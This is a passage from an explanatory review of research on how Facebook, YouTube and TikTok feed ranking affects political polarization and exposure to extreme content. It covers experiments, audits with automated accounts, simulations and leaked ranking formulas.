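None of the three experiments detectably changed political polarization. Nyhan and colleagues, who give the most detail, registered eight main outcomes in advance, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, on voting and views of the candidates, was 0.056 SD, with bounds from 0.001 to 0.111. The team could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD on any of the eight. None of their 272 estimates for subgroups, such as conservatives or people with little knowledge of politics, was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

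The smallest effect on affective polarization that the study could reliably detect was 0.019 SD, so it would probably have detected a reduction as large as the 0.027 SD that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's reranked feeds later produced. Guess and colleagues' chronological experiment found no significant change in issue polarization, affective polarization or political knowledge, but it may have been less sensitive. If its roughly 23,000 participants were split evenly, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.04 SD or larger, although using survey data from before the experiment can lower that threshold and survey weights can raise it.

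Messing, citing the researchers Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham, argues that the data were too noisy to detect small effects that might compound over years. Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same, but suggested that three months might be too short or that people had many other sources of information. Nyhan's team notes that, for ethical reasons, its experiment only reduced like-minded content, and that increasing it might have had a larger effect. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests another reason for the lack of change, since people who leave a ranked feed keep following the accounts they found through it.

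Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds and reshared. The experiments also could not measure how ranking changes what people write, as Milli and colleagues point out. Political parties had told Facebook that ranking did change what they posted.

*Science* put the words "Wired to Split" on its cover, and Meta presented the papers as clearing the company. Messing thinks both went beyond the data. He has a stake in the subject because he used to work at Facebook and Twitter, but the numbers support his view. The experiments do show that three months of a different feed barely affected the attitudes of people who had used Facebook for years.

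### What was available, what was shown and what people clicked

Experiments that change a feed cannot easily show at what stage like-minded content enters it. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) was the first attempt to find out on Facebook. It used six months of data on 10.1 million users to compare the news links their friends shared, the links that appeared in their feeds, and the links they clicked. Friend networks and clicks filtered out more opposing news than ranking did. The sample included only the small minority of users who declared their politics on their profiles. Critics also objected that the study treated users' friend networks as their own choice, even though Facebook recommends friends. Messing later accepted this criticism.

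González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, extended the method to 208 million users. They studied 640,000 political news links from 35,000 websites, each shared more than 100 times between 1 September 2020 and 1 February 2021. For each link, they counted the potential audience (people who could have seen it in their feeds), the exposed audience (people who did see it) and the engaged audience (people who clicked, liked, reacted, commented or reshared). The difference between the potential and exposed audiences mostly reflects ranking, although it also depends on how often people log in and how far they scroll. The difference between the exposed and engaged audiences reflects what people do with the posts they see.

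The team measured how separate the two sides were with a segregation index, which runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives see exactly the same things, to 1, when they share nothing. The index is the average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives saw, minus the same average for what liberals saw. Suppose 80 conservatives and 20 liberals see one link, and 20 conservatives and 80 liberals see another. The average is 68 percent for conservatives (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20) and 32 percent for liberals, so the index is 0.36. Among people who saw political news on Facebook, the index was about 0.35 when the team grouped links by website.

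When links were grouped by website, segregation increased from the potential to the exposed audience, and González-Bailón and colleagues concluded that ranking had made the two sides more separate. Messing (2023) replied in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, that individual links are the better unit. A site such as YouTube hosts both left-wing and right-wing videos, so counting all its links together makes its audience look mixed. When links were measured individually, segregation was much higher but about the same before and after ranking.

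The two measures can disagree. Suppose both links in the example are on YouTube, and two news sites have one link each, one with an audience split 80 to 20 and the other 20 to 80. Counted by link, the index is still 0.36. Counted by website, it is 0.18, because YouTube's audience is now evenly split. If the ranker stops showing the YouTube links, the index by website doubles to 0.36, while the index by link stays the same. Messing suggests a similar shift away from sites with mixed audiences as one possible explanation, though he did not test it.

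In their published response, González-Bailón and Lazer did not dispute that the overall index by link was flat, but argued that it combined opposite changes. Ranking increased segregation for links posted by friends and by Pages, and reduced it sharply for links in Groups. It also increased segregation among people with a strong interest in politics, and enlarged the cluster of links seen almost only by conservatives. Messing agrees on this pattern and differs mainly in considering the increases small.

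Far more news reached an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one. Of the political links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97 percent reached more conservatives than liberals, although false links were a very small share of the total. The team found that ranking did not make the audience for misinformation more segregated. Messing reads the data as showing that ranking made both sides' feeds more liberal than the posts available to them. That would be the reverse of the right's advantage on Twitter, and he suspects that Facebook demoted or removed more conservative posts for breaking its rules.

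### How much of the segregation came from ranking

For political news, most of the separation already existed in the posts from people's friends, Pages and Groups before ranking. Measured by link, ranking added no separation overall, because a small increase for friends and Pages offset a decrease for Groups. Pages and Groups were more segregated sources than friends, apparently because political taste influences people's choice of Pages and Groups more than their choice of friends. The chronological experiment had a similar result for content of every kind, with 48.1 percent of the unranked feed still coming from like-minded sources, compared with 53.7 percent of the ranked feed.

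Facebook may still have influenced users' choice of the rest through its recommendations of friends, Pages and Groups, which the project did not test. If someone joined a partisan Group in 2018 because Facebook suggested it, that Group's posts would appear in both feeds in 2020, and each study would count them as part of the inventory.

No one would have predicted these results from the engagement objective alone. The ranked feed showed more posts from the other side, whereas a filter bubble would have meant fewer. This could be because Facebook's formula gave comments far more weight than likes, and people comment on what they oppose. The decrease in Groups is harder to explain. González-Bailón and Lazer wrote that the reasons were unclear, and ranking by engagement could produce it only if posts with mixed audiences got the most engagement there. The lower share of untrustworthy content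 came at least partly from rules that staff had set by hand.

The division between ranking and inventory also describes Facebook as it was in 2020. González-Bailón and Lazer noted in 2023 that Facebook had since added posts that its algorithm selects from outside a user's friends, Pages and Groups. The share of segregation that comes from Meta's systems could therefore be larger now, or smaller if the added posts are mostly entertainment.

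## YouTube: recommendations and extreme videos

In 2020, most of what Facebook showed its users came from friends, Pages and Groups they had joined. YouTube relies much less on what users choose to follow. It predicts what each person wants to watch from the habits of people with similar histories, and the company attributes about 70 percent of viewing time to its recommendations. Critics argued that a system built to keep people watching would lead them to increasingly extreme videos. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

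This is a popular version of Russell's argument about long-run drift. It assumes that extreme videos hold people's attention longer than milder ones, and that watching them makes people want more. It also assumes that YouTube's objective was viewing time, which was true for only part of its history.

### From clicks to surveys

In 2011, YouTube's engineers were maximizing clicks. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, views surged after they gave a machine-learning system that goal, but users often hopped quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones. YouTube later gave the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on one promising title after another and finds only people talking about the match in their bedrooms, but the system counted each click as a success.

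YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time in March 2012, then did the same for search. If 10 percent of viewers click on a misleading video and leave after a minute, while 4 percent click on a good one and stay for eight, a system that maximizes clicks recommends the misleading video. A system that maximizes watch time recommends the good one, which averages 0.32 minutes per recommendation against 0.10. When YouTube made the change, views immediately fell by 20 percent and viewing time rose, even though both the old and new systems maximized engagement.

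In a 2012 post, YouTube said it favoured videos that increased viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Russell's argument depends on this kind of looking ahead. But YouTube described its goal as a longer viewing session, which lasts minutes or hours, and a change in someone's politics usually takes much longer.

In the same post, YouTube treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier. Kleinberg's model shows that people can also stay longer on impulse and gain less. YouTube later conceded that not all watch time is equal. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

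In YouTube's surveys, viewers rate a video from one to five stars. Time spent on a video counts as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict everyone else's answers and checks it against real answers left out of the training.

Surveys can help YouTube demote videos that people regret watching, but not extreme videos that people like. Arab News reported concerns that such a system could trap people in bubbles of misinformation and like-minded opinion. YouTube acknowledged the problem, giving the example of a viewer who is very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

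### The rule against borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube responded by announcing a hand-set rule to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its content rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change applied to less than 1 percent of videos and began in the United States.

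Outside evaluators rate sample videos, with up to nine opinions on each. YouTube trains models on these ratings, uses the models to find similar videos, and demotes borderline videos even if people would watch them to the end. For news, science and history, the company also gives a higher ranking to sources it considers authoritative, because it regards accuracy as much more important than engagement on those subjects.

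In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that views of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than half in the United States. By December, the company had made over 30 changes and reported that watch time had fallen by an average of 70 percent between the start of the programme in January and four weeks in September and October (YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*).

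The 70 percent figure covers only viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Suppose Americans watched 100 hours of borderline videos, 30 of them through such recommendations and the rest through subscriptions, searches and links. A 70 percent fall in those 30 hours would cut the total to 79. YouTube also decided which videos were borderline, and Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had independently checked its claims against data on what people watched.

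YouTube denies that the rule reduced viewing time. It says that demoting tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with no demotion. If that is right, the ranking had not been maximizing watch time before the rule, just as X's ranking fell short in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. YouTube also argues that borderline videos are no more engaging on average, and that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views. But few views may only mean that few people saw the recommendation, and an average hides the minority who like such videos most. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) cites a former employee who claimed that the system promoted problematic videos because they were more engaging, and that the company rebuffed attempts to fix this.

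The rule makes later audits hard to interpret. If researchers find few extreme recommendations after 2019, the ranking may never have favoured extreme videos, or the rule may have suppressed them. To find out which, they would have to recreate the old YouTube. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) consider this impossible. Evidence about the system Tufekci criticized has to come from records people left at the time.

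### Commenters who moved to the far right

Comments are one such record. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "Alt-right" openly promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. Large media channels served as a comparison group.

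The researchers followed people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder groups. Of those they could still track in 2018, about 12 percent, or more than 60,000 people, had commented on an Alt-right video. Among people who had commented only on media channels, the figure was about 5 percent. About 40 percent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the milder groups, and no more than 6 percent had earlier commented only on media channels.

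Many people therefore moved toward more extreme channels while YouTube was recommending videos for watch time and satisfaction. But the media group included *GQ*, *Glamour* and *Wired*, whose audiences probably cared less about politics to begin with. Alt-right channels published most of their videos from 2016 on, so people who already held alt-right views had more to comment on in 2018 than before. Some comments may also have come from opponents. Most importantly, comments do not show how people found the videos.

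Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recorded more than 2 million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who clicks on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the user had about a 4 percent chance of finding an Alt-right channel within five steps by following YouTube's channel suggestions, and about a 0.05 percent chance by following its suggested videos. Even that figure was probably too high, because the simulation ignored the more than three-quarters of suggested videos that led outside the channels in the study.

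The accounts had no viewing history, so a real fan of the Alt-lite might have received more extreme suggestions. By May 2019, YouTube had also been demoting borderline videos for several months, so the recommendations came from a system that was already changing, while the comments came from the old one.

### How real viewers reached extreme videos

Browsing records show more about how people reached extreme videos. A 2021 study led by Homa Hosseinmardi of the University of Pennsylvania analysed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, mostly before the demotion. Haroon and colleagues report that, in this study, 8.5 percent of views of extreme videos came from the homepage and 31.8 percent from recommendations beside other videos. Most of the rest came from searches, channel pages and links on other websites.

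If recommendations pulled people toward the extreme, viewers should have watched more extreme videos later in a session or after months of use. On average, they did not. People who watched extreme videos also tended to visit websites with similar content. This is the best evidence against the claim that YouTube's old recommendation system radicalized viewers. However, the finding is an average, and the data included what people clicked but not what YouTube had offered them.

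Chen and colleagues recorded both for 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020, and weighted the results to resemble the adult population. Using lists compiled by researchers and journalists, they labelled 322 channels "alternative" and 290 "extremist". The alternative label was broad enough to include Joe Rogan's podcast, which alone accounted for more than a fifth of the viewing time in that category.

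About 1.7 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist ones. Viewers who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93 percent of the views of alternative videos and 85 percent of the views of extremist ones. About half of all visits to these videos came directly from another website, compared with about 41 percent for videos from other kinds of channels.

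Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", adding one condition at a time.

| Conditions met | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| And the channel was of a more extreme type than the one on screen | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| And the viewer did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| And the viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

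One visit in 10,000 is rare, but 3 percent of American adults would be more than 7 million people. The definition also misses gradual change. If someone follows a recommendation to an alternative channel, subscribes, and watches similar videos for the next two months, only the first visit counts. The study did not include phones, and the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds.

Many participants may also have changed before the study began. Those who scored high on a 2018 survey of hostility to women watched far more of both kinds of channel in 2020 than other participants. They may have gone looking for videos that matched their views, or YouTube may have helped form those views before 2018. Some of their subscriptions could have started with a recommendation, as some follows on X did in Gauthier's experiment.

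When participants watched an alternative video, 48 percent of the recommendations beside it led to other alternative videos. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news or entertainment videos. A system that accurately predicts viewing time should produce this pattern, because subscribers are more likely than other viewers to watch the next video. Maximizing viewing time should therefore lead YouTube to serve an existing audience well. Predicting that it will also radicalize the general public requires assuming that extreme videos hold the attention of people who have shown no interest in them, which neither study supports.

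### Automated accounts with a political history

Haroon and colleagues created 100,000 automated accounts and had each watch 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds per video. They rated each video from −1 (left) to +1 (right) based on whom the people who shared it on Twitter followed. For example, if those people followed 30 well-known conservatives and 10 well-known liberals in total, the video's score was (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5.

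After this training, the top homepage video was very left-wing for 58 percent of the very left-wing accounts, and very right-wing for 65.5 percent of the very right-wing ones. Some opposing videos still appeared. The accounts then followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row. The average score of the matching videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts, and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing ones.

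In a 2022 preprint of these results, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". In the published version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), they called the increases in extremity substantively small, a description that fits the numbers better.

They did find that the share of videos from "problematic" channels rose as the accounts went on. It never exceeded 2.5 percent, yet over 32 percent of all accounts, and up to 40 percent of the very right-wing ones, encountered at least one such channel. These figures are compatible. If each of 20 independent steps carries a 2.5 percent chance, the chance of at least one encounter is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. The list of problematic channels was also broad, with categories such as "Socialist" and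 "Religious Conservative" besides white nationalists and QAnon, a conspiracy movement.

In *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether YouTube treats left and right alike. In December 2022 they set up 360 new accounts on 36 phones connected to the United States. Each account watched 30 videos from one of six political groups, then 30 from the same or a different group, and finally 30 of YouTube's top recommendations. The recommendations pulled accounts away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right than from the far left. It was also harder for an account to move away from a left-leaning watch history than from a right-leaning one.

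The objective is neutral between parties, so something else must explain the difference. Left-wing videos may have held viewers better. They had the most views in the sample, and Ibrahim's team adjusted for the number of videos on each side but not for how well each video held its viewers. The borderline rule may also explain the difference. The team checked for this indirectly by searching titles and transcripts for headlines that fact-checkers had rated false, and found them spread evenly across the political groups. But YouTube's evaluators also mark videos down for being intolerant, which this check would not detect.

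YouTube also recommended more left-wing than right-wing political videos to accounts with no history. Of these videos, 51 percent were centrist, 42 percent left-wing and 6 percent right-wing. But only about 3 percent of all recommendations to these accounts were political. Each of the 272 accounts received 20 recommendations, so roughly 160 were political, and about 10 of those were right-wing.

Haroon's centrist accounts showed the opposite pattern, with right-wing or very right-wing videos making up 44 percent of their top homepage videos. The two teams used different training videos and rated videos differently. Haroon's accounts were not logged in and had watched 100 videos, while Ibrahim's were logged in and had watched none. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, warn that an audit involves many such decisions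 and that each has a drawback. A claim that YouTube leans left or right should therefore include the measure and the kind of account used.

### A real viewer's path and a recommended one

None of these designs shows what a particular person would have watched by following only the recommendations. To find out, Hosseinmardi and colleagues built automated accounts using the viewing histories of real people. They chose 125 histories, 32 mostly centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing, from a panel of 87,988 Americans who had let the company Nielsen record their desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022.

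For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. Of the other three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers measured how partisan each path was by the channels on it.

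The four paths differed little for centrist viewers. For far-right viewers, all three rules led to less partisan videos than the ones the person actually watched, and the gap widened with the number of far-right videos in the first 60. In the sidebar, each additional far-right video widened the gap by about 0.003 on a scale where the standard deviation of all videos was 0.08, so 30 more would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

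The team also tested how quickly YouTube adapts when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Accounts watched 30 of them, then switched to videos a centrist viewer had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. When accounts started with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the homepage took longer to change, but the sidebar didn't.

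Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it. This is strong evidence that YouTube in 2023 did not push far-right viewers beyond what they already watched. However, the real viewers in the comparison were also exposed to recommendations. Suppose a sidebar offers 20 videos, 4 of them far-right. A far-right fan clicks on one of the 4 every time, while an account that picks at random does so only a fifth of the time. The random account's viewing looks more moderate, although the fan found every far-right video in the sidebar. The experiment does not show how much far-right video such people would watch if YouTube stopped recommending it.

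The accounts also replayed months of viewing in two to three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers.

### Why automated accounts and people can differ

By 2022, studies using automated accounts seemed to show that YouTube favoured extreme videos, but studies of real viewers showed that it was not driving people to watch them. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) named this puzzle and used a simulation to propose an explanation.

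The simulation has 600 users, arranged politically from left to right, and 600 videos, of which 75 are far-left, 125 left, 200 centrist, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each user gets a certain value from each type of video. Centrist videos appeal to many people, and far-left and far-right videos to only a few.

The recommender in the simulation knows nothing about politics. It finds the 10 users whose histories most resemble the viewer's and scores each video by how many of them have watched it, giving more weight to the closest matches:

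score = (sum of the similarities of the matched users who watched the video) / (sum of the similarities of all the matched users).

If a user has three matches with similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a video watched by the first and third scores (0.8 + 0.2)/1.5, or 0.67. The user sees 20 videos at a time and picks one. Users do this an average of 60 times each, and their choices give the recommender its data. The researchers then erase one user's history, give that user a single starting video, and compare two ways of choosing.

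In one version, the user picked videos at random, like an automated account. Whatever the first video was, far-left and far-right videos became more common in the recommendations as the user went on. When the first video was far-right, the share of recommendations that were far-right rose from about 13 percent to about 17 percent after 20 steps. In the other version, users were more likely to pick videos they valued. In that version, centrists were rarely offered extreme videos and rarely picked them. On average, users watched fewer extreme videos than they would have if they had chosen from the whole catalogue by their own taste.

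Both results can be true. For example, a hypothetical centrist user might value a centrist video at 1, a moderately left or right one at 0.5 and an extreme one at 0.1.

| | Extreme | Moderate left or right | Centrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos in the catalogue | 150 | 250 | 200 |
| Share the user would watch, choosing from the whole catalogue by taste | 4.4% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| Videos in a list of 20 recommendations | 3 | 7 | 10 |
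| Share an automated account would watch, choosing from the list at random | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Share the user would watch, choosing from the list by taste | 2.2% | 25.4% | 72.5% |

An audit with automated accounts would find that 15 percent of viewing was extreme, more than three times what this user would choose without the recommender. But the recommender roughly halves the real user's extreme viewing. The next list will probably contain even fewer extreme videos, because the recommender learns from what the user picks.

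The explanation does not depend on politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same result for Japanese carpentry or any other subject that a few people love and most ignore. The recommender in their explanation bases its predictions only on what similar people have watched and does not maximize viewing time, so the pattern in the audits could arise even if YouTube did not maximize viewing time.

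Horta Ribeiro's team presents its model as an existence proof, meaning that it shows a possible explanation without establishing that it is the true one. The team tried a single set of parameters. The model assumes that users' tastes never change, so it cannot show the drift that Russell feared. The puzzle has also shrunk. The team relied on Haroon's preprint, whose claim about increasingly radical videos became much weaker in the published version. In the other two 2023 audits, accounts that followed the recommendations moved away from the extremes.

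In Haroon's study, 32 percent of accounts encountered a problematic channel, while 3 percent of Chen's participants followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel that they did not already follow. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different lists and definitions. But an account that always accepts the next video should encounter more such channels than a person who can choose something else.

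### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Even if people watch what YouTube recommends, watching must also change them for the radicalization claim to hold. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in naturalistic experiments and found limited effects.

The result counts against the idea that a few one-sided sessions transform an ordinary viewer. It agrees with the 2020 Facebook experiments and, like them, doesn't rule out slow change over years. A strong effect on a few susceptible people could also fail to show up in an average, and in Chen's study fewer than one in a hundred people accounted for most of the viewing of extremist videos.

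### YouTube Shorts

Recent audits have examined Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical videos that users swipe through. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) compared chains of recommendations that started from videos about the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's election with chains that started from general videos. After the first recommendation, the political chains abruptly moved off topic toward entertainment, and the videos became more cheerful and more popular.

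Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, reached a similar result by another method. They extracted the most distinctive still images from each video, used software to caption them, and converted both images and captions into lists of numbers, with similar videos getting similar numbers. Chains of recommendations that began with politically sensitive subjects shifted in content differently from chains that began with general ones.

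This drift is the opposite of the one Tufekci feared. Watch time could explain it if most people watch entertainment for longer than videos about a territorial dispute. A hand-set rule against sensitive subjects could also produce it, and so could the mix of videos available on YouTube. Nearly everything Ibrahim's new accounts saw on the YouTube homepage was non-political, so recommendations will probably move away from politics quickly when the system has little information about a viewer.

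Varying how long accounts watch videos could help separate these explanations. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) did this in *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, including accounts that skipped quickly, and used the language model GPT-4o to judge how closely each video matched the subject. They found that viewing behaviour affected how far the recommendations drifted. The most informative test would be an account that watches every political Short to the end and skips everything else. A ranker that maximizes viewing time should keep showing that account politics, so a steady drift to entertainment would suggest that a rule caused it.

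## TikTok: watch time, manual promotion and political skew

TikTok opens on its For You feed, which plays one short video at a time for the user to watch or swipe past, whereas YouTube viewers can also choose videos from a homepage, a sidebar or a list of subscriptions. On other networks, relationships between users help decide what spreads, but *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) describes TikTok's distribution of videos as purely algorithmic. If knowing the algorithm's objective is enough to predict what any major feed shows, it should be enough for TikTok's.

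### The leaked formula

In December 2021, Ben Smith of the New York Times described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101" in *How TikTok reads your mind*. Engineers in Beijing had written it for nontechnical colleagues, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. An employee disturbed by videos that could encourage self-harm gave it to the newspaper. TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic, as Gizmodo reported. It contains a simplified formula for scoring videos:

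score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the letters. P is probably the predicted probability of an action, E the expected playing time, and V the ranking weight. If so, the formula works like X's, except that one term is an amount of time. The weights are not public.

Tech Brew's *TikTok provides details recommendation system* (2020) summarized a list TikTok had published that June of what its feed takes into account. TikTok listed finishing a video, sharing it and following its creator as strong signals, and device, language and country as weak ones. The leaked formula leaves out sharing and following, but both accounts can be right, because a model can use a past share to predict how long someone will watch even if the score gives no points for sharing.

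The formula also has no penalty for rejecting a video, although the 2020 list includes the "Not Interested" button. The real formula may include such a penalty. Users have long suspected that the button does little. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tests TikTok's feed controls by copying an automated account and comparing how the copies' feeds develop under different controls.

The leaked document lists four goals, "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value", but the system mainly optimizes for retention (whether users come back) and time spent, according to TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'*. The formula can conflict with both. If people play a short joke for 12 seconds on average and a longer rant for 25, and react to both equally often, the formula ranks the rant higher. But if 5 percent of viewers close the app after each joke and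 15 percent after each rant, viewers watch an average of 20 videos, or four minutes, in a feed of jokes, and fewer than seven videos, or about two and three-quarter minutes, in a feed of rants. To increase time spent, staff would have to adjust the weights.

Little of this is unusual. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the engine "traditional stuff" and credited TikTok's success to its huge volume of data and highly engaged users, according to FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). In *TikTok's Secret Sauce*, Narayanan (2023) also rejected the idea that TikTok's algorithm is more advanced than those of its peers.

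### How much of the feed follows from past behaviour

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues estimated how much of a feed can be traced to what the user did earlier. They used data that 347 people had requested from TikTok under European privacy law and donated to researchers. They analyzed the first 1,000 videos seen by each of the 220 people who had seen at least that many.

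The researchers counted a video as personalized if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag or creator with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end. In most parts of the feeds, more than half of the videos qualified. To estimate how many matches happen by chance, the researchers shuffled videos between users, and 20 percent still qualified. So did 31 percent of the videos shown to automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed at random between December 2022 and January 2023.

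Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok drew on users' interests for 30 to 50 percent of these videos. If 50 percent of videos meet a condition, including every personalized video and, by chance, 20 percent of the others, then 37.5 percent are personalized (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5), which is within that range. The true share could be higher, because TikTok may match videos to users in ways that can't be detected from hashtags and creators.

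The researchers call the remaining videos exploration. TikTok may show them to learn more about a user or to keep the user from getting bored. For either purpose, TikTok can skip the video with the highest predicted score, a step the leaked formula doesn't include.

The study found that liking and following drive personalization most. Among the 40 users with the most personalized feeds, 14 percent of videos got a like and 30 percent came from followed accounts, compared with 3 and 2 percent among the 40 with the least personalized feeds. The two groups differed less in how much of each video they watched (93 and 84 percent). But likes and follows were also among the conditions for counting a video as personalized, so the method itself creates part of the difference between the groups. Someone who likes 14 percent of videos has about seven liked ones among the last 50 for the next video to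 match, while someone who likes 3 percent has one or two.

Boeker and Urman used automated accounts, which do not have this problem, and also found that following mattered most and liking came next. An earlier Wall Street Journal investigation, which Vombatkere's team describes, used more than 100 automated accounts and found that watch time alone strongly shaped the feed. Accounts that lingered on videos about depression often got many more of them.

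These findings may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that their results reproduced poorly and soon went out of date. Accounts that liked videos at random saw a wide range of subjects at first, and TikTok concentrated on their apparent interests only after about 1,000 videos. Accounts that followed creators got a much smaller share of personalized videos than Vombatkere estimated, which may mean that TikTok had begun to test a wider range of videos on new users.

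TikTok also explains its recommendations to users, under the label "why this video". Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, who also worked on the donated-data study, audited these explanations in a separate paper. An automated account is useful for this because its whole history is known, so if TikTok cites comments that the account never wrote, the explanation is false. But a true explanation may not be why TikTok showed the video. In the shuffled feeds, one video in five matched the user's behaviour by chance, so "you liked similar videos" could be accurate for a video that TikTok had shown for some other purpose.

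### Videos that staff promote by hand

In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed a practice that TikTok employees call heating. An internal document defined it as "boosting videos into the For You feed through operation intervention", according to Complex's *TikTok employees can choose which videos go viral*. Staff enter the number of views they want a video to have, and the system delivers them. The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral* reports that TikTok often used heating to court influencers and brands.

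TikTok normally shows a new video to a small group first, then to more people if that group responds well. Heating, TikTok's term for manual promotion, skips this test.

According to the internal documents, heated videos drew about 1 to 2 percent of daily views. TikTok told eMarketer that promoted content made up about 0.002 percent of the videos in For You feeds, and that only a few people could approve it in the United States (*TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven*, 2023). TikTok's figure may cover only the United States, and it may be a share of videos rather than views. If 0.002 percent of videos drew 1 percent of all views, they would have averaged 500 times the audience of the average video, which is possible for videos that staff set out to make viral.

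TikTok acknowledges heating, whereas Musk denied the boost that Twitter reportedly gave his posts. Nobody could have predicted from the formula which creators TikTok's staff would choose, although a defender of the engagement explanation could say that heating serves engagement in the long run, since popular creators attract viewers and "creator value" is one of the goals in the leaked document.

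### The 2024 election

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, whose audit of YouTube had found a lean to the left, ran a similar test on TikTok before the 2024 presidential election (*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, 2026). From 30 April to 4 November, they created 21 accounts a week, each on its own phone, with locations set to New York, Texas or Georgia. They spent a day playing up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party on most of the accounts. They then played the accounts' For You feeds for six days. Of 567 runs, 323 produced usable data, with more than 280,000 recommended videos.

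Three language models classified the videos from their transcripts, which were available for 23 percent of the unique videos. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The accounts trained on Democratic videos received about 7.5 percent more content favouring the other side than the Republican ones. Both figures appear to be percentage-point differences. The next table breaks down the content favouring the other side.

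| Share of recommendations that | Democratic accounts | Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Attacked the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |

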